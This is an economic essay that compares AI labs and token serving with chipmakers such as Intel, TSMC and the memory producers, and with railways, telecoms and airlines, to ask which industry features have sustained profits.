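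Intel's 10-nanometre generation of manufacturing technology then ran late. Intel had planned it for about 2016, but chips didn't ship in volume until 2019. ICLE blames Intel's decision to push older printing machines further instead of adopting extreme ultraviolet ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC's comparable process also began without the new machines and reached volume production in 2018. Intel was attempting a harder target with the old equipment.

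The delay hurt Intel more because it both designed and manufactured its chips. It had designed its next processors for the late process, so they were late too. AMD no longer owned factories, and when GlobalFoundries stopped trying to make the most advanced chips in 2018, AMD had its new processors made at TSMC. A lab that designs its models around a single chip of its own would run a similar risk to Intel's, which is a reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to keep several chip suppliers.

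In 2024 Intel had a gross margin of 32.7%, and its manufacturing division lost $13.3 billion. The division lost another $10.3 billion in 2025, spending $1.58 for every dollar of revenue. Nearly all of that revenue came from Intel's own product divisions, and Intel sets the prices they pay, which partly determines the size of the loss. But the product and manufacturing businesses together earned only $2.4 billion on product sales of $49.1 billion.

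Demand for AI has since helped Intel. In the third quarter of 2026 its data-centre sales rose 78% and its gross margin reached 43%, but its manufacturing division still lost $1.9 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Intel wants outside customers to help fill its factories, but Blackwood notes that it announced no new large customer for its next process, 14A. Winning outside customers is hard because Intel also competes with them. Intel has warned that it may pause or drop 14A if no major customer signs up.

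### Matching the parts of the two industries

| Chip industry | Nearest equivalent for tokens | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Model design and training | Well: expensive, and finished before the first sale |
| Design file sent to the factory | Trained weights | Poorly: weights run on many kinds of machine |
| Factory | Serving fleet | Poorly: many companies can buy or rent one |
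| Manufacturing process | Serving software | Partly: both improve with use, but much of the software is free |
| Process design kit | Common formats and open serving software | Well: both let separate firms work together |
| Integrated manufacturer | Google | Partly: it designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them |
| Designer without a factory | Anthropic, OpenAI | Well, though both run their own serving software |

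Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, likens the contest between Nvidia and Google to the one between TSMC and Intel. Nvidia, like a foundry, supplies everybody, while Google builds for itself. Hutcheson says the cloud companies' own chips, like Formula 1 cars, do one job very well, but that they need general-purpose chips beside them. Google has since begun selling TPUs to other labs, much as Intel opened its factories to outsiders. Labs that buy TPUs depend on a competitor, as the first independent chip designers did before TSMC became a neutral supplier.

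Chipmakers and AI labs both spend heavily before each new generation. In 2021 TSMC spent the equivalent of more than 60% of its revenue on factories, equipment and research. Anthropic spent a similar share on research alone in the first half of 2026. Both have to commit the money before they know how good the next generation will be or how many customers will want it.

The leading product has a short life in both industries, but an old chip factory keeps bringing in money and an old model mostly doesn't. TSMC's 7-nanometre process still brought in 10% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, eight years after volume production began. ICLE cites independent estimates that it was TSMC's most profitable process in 2024, ahead of two newer ones. Many chips don't need the latest technology, and redesigning them for a newer process costs money. On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share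 of revenue typically halves within three months, so a lab has far less time to recover what it spent on the model.

AI labs benefit less than chip foundries from what they learn by producing at high volume, because more of that knowledge reaches their rivals. A foundry's skill lies in thousands of adjustments to machines, materials and temperatures, which a rival can't see by examining the finished chip. But when someone improves the free software used to run AI models, every company that hosts models can use the improvement.

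Chips and tokens differ most clearly in how hard it is to move production. A customer who leaves TSMC has to redesign and retest the chip for another manufacturer's process. Apple split its iPhone processors between Samsung and TSMC for a time, found the arrangement very hard to manage and settled on TSMC. An open-weight model can run at dozens of hosts on the day of its release. Even moving a model to a very different chip can take only a couple of months, as it did with Jalapeño. No company dominates token production the way TSMC dominates advanced chips, and a data centre doesn't depend on a secret process.

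A lab with a closed model keeps its design secret. That makes it more like Nvidia than like Intel or TSMC, since Nvidia also owns a design and hires others to manufacture it. Nvidia earns an operating margin of 67%, and its lead has lasted for years. Developers have written a great deal of software for its chips, and a competitor has to persuade them to rewrite it. Labs have less of this protection, because software that uses one lab's model will usually work with a rival's.

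Joint design of chips and products survived the rise of foundries, but most companies that do it don't own the factory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fabless IDMs Redefine The Leading Edge* describes cloud and car companies that design chips around their own software and have foundries make them. Apple did it first with the iPhone. The gain from fitting the chip to the product has to justify giving up the volume of a mass-market chip. Stefan Poledna, a technology chief at the car-software company TTTech Auto, doubts that a carmaker gains by designing a chip for one million cars when a supplier can spread the cost of a similar one over 30 million.

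The labs' most promising form of integration follows the same pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic tailor their models to their own harnesses and products but rent most of their machines, and the history of the chip industry gives them little reason to own the data centers.

### Memory chips

Memory makers are not reliably profitable, which makes them a difficult case for the integration prediction. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron design their chips and make them in their own factories, because a memory cell's design is hard to separate from the process that makes it. They spend enormous sums, and each generation takes scarce engineering skill. By the logic that favours integrated labs, these companies should be reliably profitable.

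| Company | Designs the chips it makes? | Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Yes | 2010 | 66% |
| Intel | Yes | 2024 | 33% |
| Intel | Yes | Third quarter of 2026 | 43% |
| Micron | Yes | Financial year 2018 | 59% |
| Micron | Yes | Financial year 2023 | −9% |
| Micron | Yes | June to August 2026 | 87% |
| TSMC | No | 2010 | 49% |
| TSMC | No | Third quarter of 2026 | 66% |
| GlobalFoundries | No | 2024 | About 25% |

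Most memory chips follow common standards, so a computer maker can replace one supplier's chip with another's. Better joint design lowers a memory maker's costs, but its competitors make similar gains, and competition passes most of the savings on to buyers. Intel began as a memory company. It left the main memory business in 1985, when Japanese manufacturers were undercutting it, and turned to processors, which its customers couldn't replace so easily.

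Memory chip prices swing sharply because factory costs are fixed and demand responds little to price. Suppose a chip sells for $10 and costs $3 in materials, power and wages, plus $4 to cover the factory. Then the makers together produce 10% more chips than buyers want at that price. A phone maker won't put much more memory in a phone just because memory is cheap that month, so suppose each 1% price cut raises sales by only 0.2%. To sell the extra chips, the price has to fall by about 38%, to $6.20. The makers now lose 80 cents on each chip, but they keep producing because each one still brings in $3.20 more than its materials, power and wages cost. They cancel new factories, demand catches up a couple of years later, and the price jumps.

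A small number of sellers doesn't prevent this. Many companies made memory in the 1990s, but by the time of the 2023 losses, bankruptcies and mergers had left Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron with almost the whole market for the main type.

Like chips, tokens have high fixed costs, especially for labs with long computing contracts, but demand for tokens responds more to price. If a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1%, as spending in 2026 roughly suggests, a 10% surplus would lower the price by only 9%. But the surplus could be much larger than 10%, because better software can double existing chips' output within months. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that the AI build-out can cover its costs only if demand for tokens roughly doubles every year for four years, a sixteenfold rise. Depending on how fast efficiency improves,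 demand would have to grow 1.6 to 2.4 times a year, or about 7 to 33 times over the four years.

Tokens are also less standard than memory. A buyer can check a memory chip against a published specification, but no comparable standard exists for the quality of a model's answers. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) argues that inference could trade like electricity, with spot prices and contracts for future delivery, once buyers and sellers trust a common way to grade and meter it. Trustworthy grades would probably hurt a lab whose reputation is better than its model, but they could help a lab whose model really is better to justify a higher price.

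TSMC is almost the opposite of the memory makers. It doesn't design chips, and it buys its most important machines from ASML, which also sells them to Samsung and Intel. TSMC earns its margin because it runs those machines better than anyone else and because customers build their designs around its process. Other foundries have the same business model without these advantages. GlobalFoundries doesn't make the most advanced chips, and its margin is less than half of TSMC's.

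### Railways, fibre and airlines

Narayanan and Kapur looked for the same pattern in six industries that needed huge investments: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. They conclude that in the first four, competition or regulation left the companies that built the capacity with thin margins, and most of the benefit went to the businesses that used it. Cloud computing and TSMC are their exceptions.

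The telecom boom of the late 1990s is the closest precedent for the token glut that people fear. According to figures Narayanan and Kapur cite, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, or almost sixfold a year, and the crash wiped out about $2 trillion of stock-market value. Much of the growth came from better equipment at the ends of the cables, which let each strand of fiber carry far more traffic than its owners had planned for. Better serving software similarly lets each AI chip produce more tokens.

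Airlines have net margins of 2% to 4%, often too low to cover their cost of capital. The newsletter Capital Gains gives a reason that also applies to container shipping. By the time one company has proved that a route makes money, competitors can order the same ships or aircraft and start their own service. Container ships made fortunes for Asian manufacturers and American retailers, while the shipowners had to keep buying bigger ones. A lab's rivals can order the same Nvidia chips, though in 2026 they have to wait for them.

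*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) applies the railway precedent to model developers and adds the effect of large customers. Standard Oil could bargain down its freight rates because railways needed its business more than it needed any one railway. Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and they have some of the same bargaining power as long as OpenAI and Google sell comparable models.

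### Whether regulation explains the thin margins

Kshirsagar reads the same history differently, as Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge. Railways and utilities often did become monopolies or near-monopolies. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, argues that three limits, which regulation did much to impose, stopped the owners from profiting fully from this power:

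- They charged by weight, distance or kilowatt-hour, and regulators eventually controlled the rates, so they couldn't take a share of a farmer's or factory's gains.
- They couldn't see which of their customers were using the service most profitably.
- They found it hard to enter their customers' businesses, and regulators blocked some who tried.

Kshirsagar thinks AI companies face none of these limits. No regulator caps the price of a token, and AI companies can see patterns in how customers use their models and already offer competing applications. He contrasts a company that builds on a lab's model, which rents the reasoning as well as the computing, with Netflix, which rented Amazon's servers but wrote its own software.

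The dates support him only in part. The US Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, and by Kshirsagar's account it had little effect for nearly two decades. Many railways had gone bankrupt before then, after building more track than the traffic could pay for. Some states controlled rates earlier, so state regulation may have contributed to those failures, but federal regulation can't have caused them.

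Airlines are stronger evidence against him, though he doesn't discuss them. The United States stopped controlling air fares in 1978. *AI Inference Is Becoming a Utility* points out that deregulation removed a price floor, and that Pan Am, Eastern and TWA eventually disappeared. The industry's margins are still thin.

Regulation sometimes protected profit. Phenomenal World (2026) describes how American regulators guaranteed electricity companies a rate of return after the Second World War, which made them confident enough to build power stations ahead of demand. Some railway investors also did very well. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* notes that the government gave railway companies land along their tracks from 1862 and that owners used public subsidies to build private empires. Their fortunes came partly from land and finance, so a company's freight profits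 don't include everything its owners made.

Kshirsagar's point about pricing is his weakest for AI. A lab that charges by the token gets the same amount however much the customer gains, just as a railway did with grain. Competition has also held prices down without a regulator, most visibly when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. His other two points are stronger. OpenAI's move into legal software shows that a lab can enter its customers' markets much more easily than a railway could start farming. Kshirsagar himself sees open-weight models as the main force that could spread the gains more widely.

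### Features that went with lasting profit

| Industry | Could rivals get equivalent capacity? | Could customers switch easily? | Result for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Yes, by building another line | Only where lines competed | High returns during shortage, then many bankruptcies |
| Electricity | Rarely, once regulators granted local monopolies | No | Steady profit at a regulated rate |
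| Telecoms and fibre | Yes | Often | Boom, then collapse |
| Airlines | Yes, by ordering the same aircraft | Yes | Net margins of 2% to 4% |
| Memory chips | Yes, but only two or three rivals | Yes | Very large profits and heavy losses by turns |
| Cloud computing | Yes, but only a few giants at full scale | No | Operating margin of 39% at Amazon |
| Most advanced chips | No | No | Operating margin of 59% at TSMC |

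Every row shows heavy investment, so investment can't explain the differences. Integration can't either, because the memory makers were integrated, and so was Intel in both its best and worst years. The industries with lasting profit had customers who couldn't easily leave. TSMC also had an ability that rivals couldn't buy from a supplier, and regulators kept rivals out of the electricity industry. Shortages produced high returns in railways and memory, but only until new capacity arrived.

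Seven industries are a small sample, and it is easy to find explanations that fit after seeing who succeeded. Narayanan and Kapur therefore rely on economic theory as well as history. Still, cloud computing shows how a business that rents out ordinary machines can make customers reluctant to leave. Cloud companies charged fees to move data out, sold discounts for committed spending and added services that worked only on their own systems. Narayanan and Kapur compare these methods to those of business software companies, which have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

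Plain tokens resemble airline seats in both middle columns of the table, except that a closed model can stay ahead for a few months. An agent with a year of a company's memory and permissions is closer to cloud computing. Earlier companies also tried to escape thin margins by selling applications and services, as the labs are doing, with mixed results. IBM escaped falling hardware margins by selling services to corporate customers it already knew well, and later sold its PC business to Lenovo. Telephone companies tried for years to do more than carry other firms' traffic. AT&T bought the media group Time Warner and Verizon bought internet businesses, but most of the profit from the traffic went to companies such as Google and Facebook.
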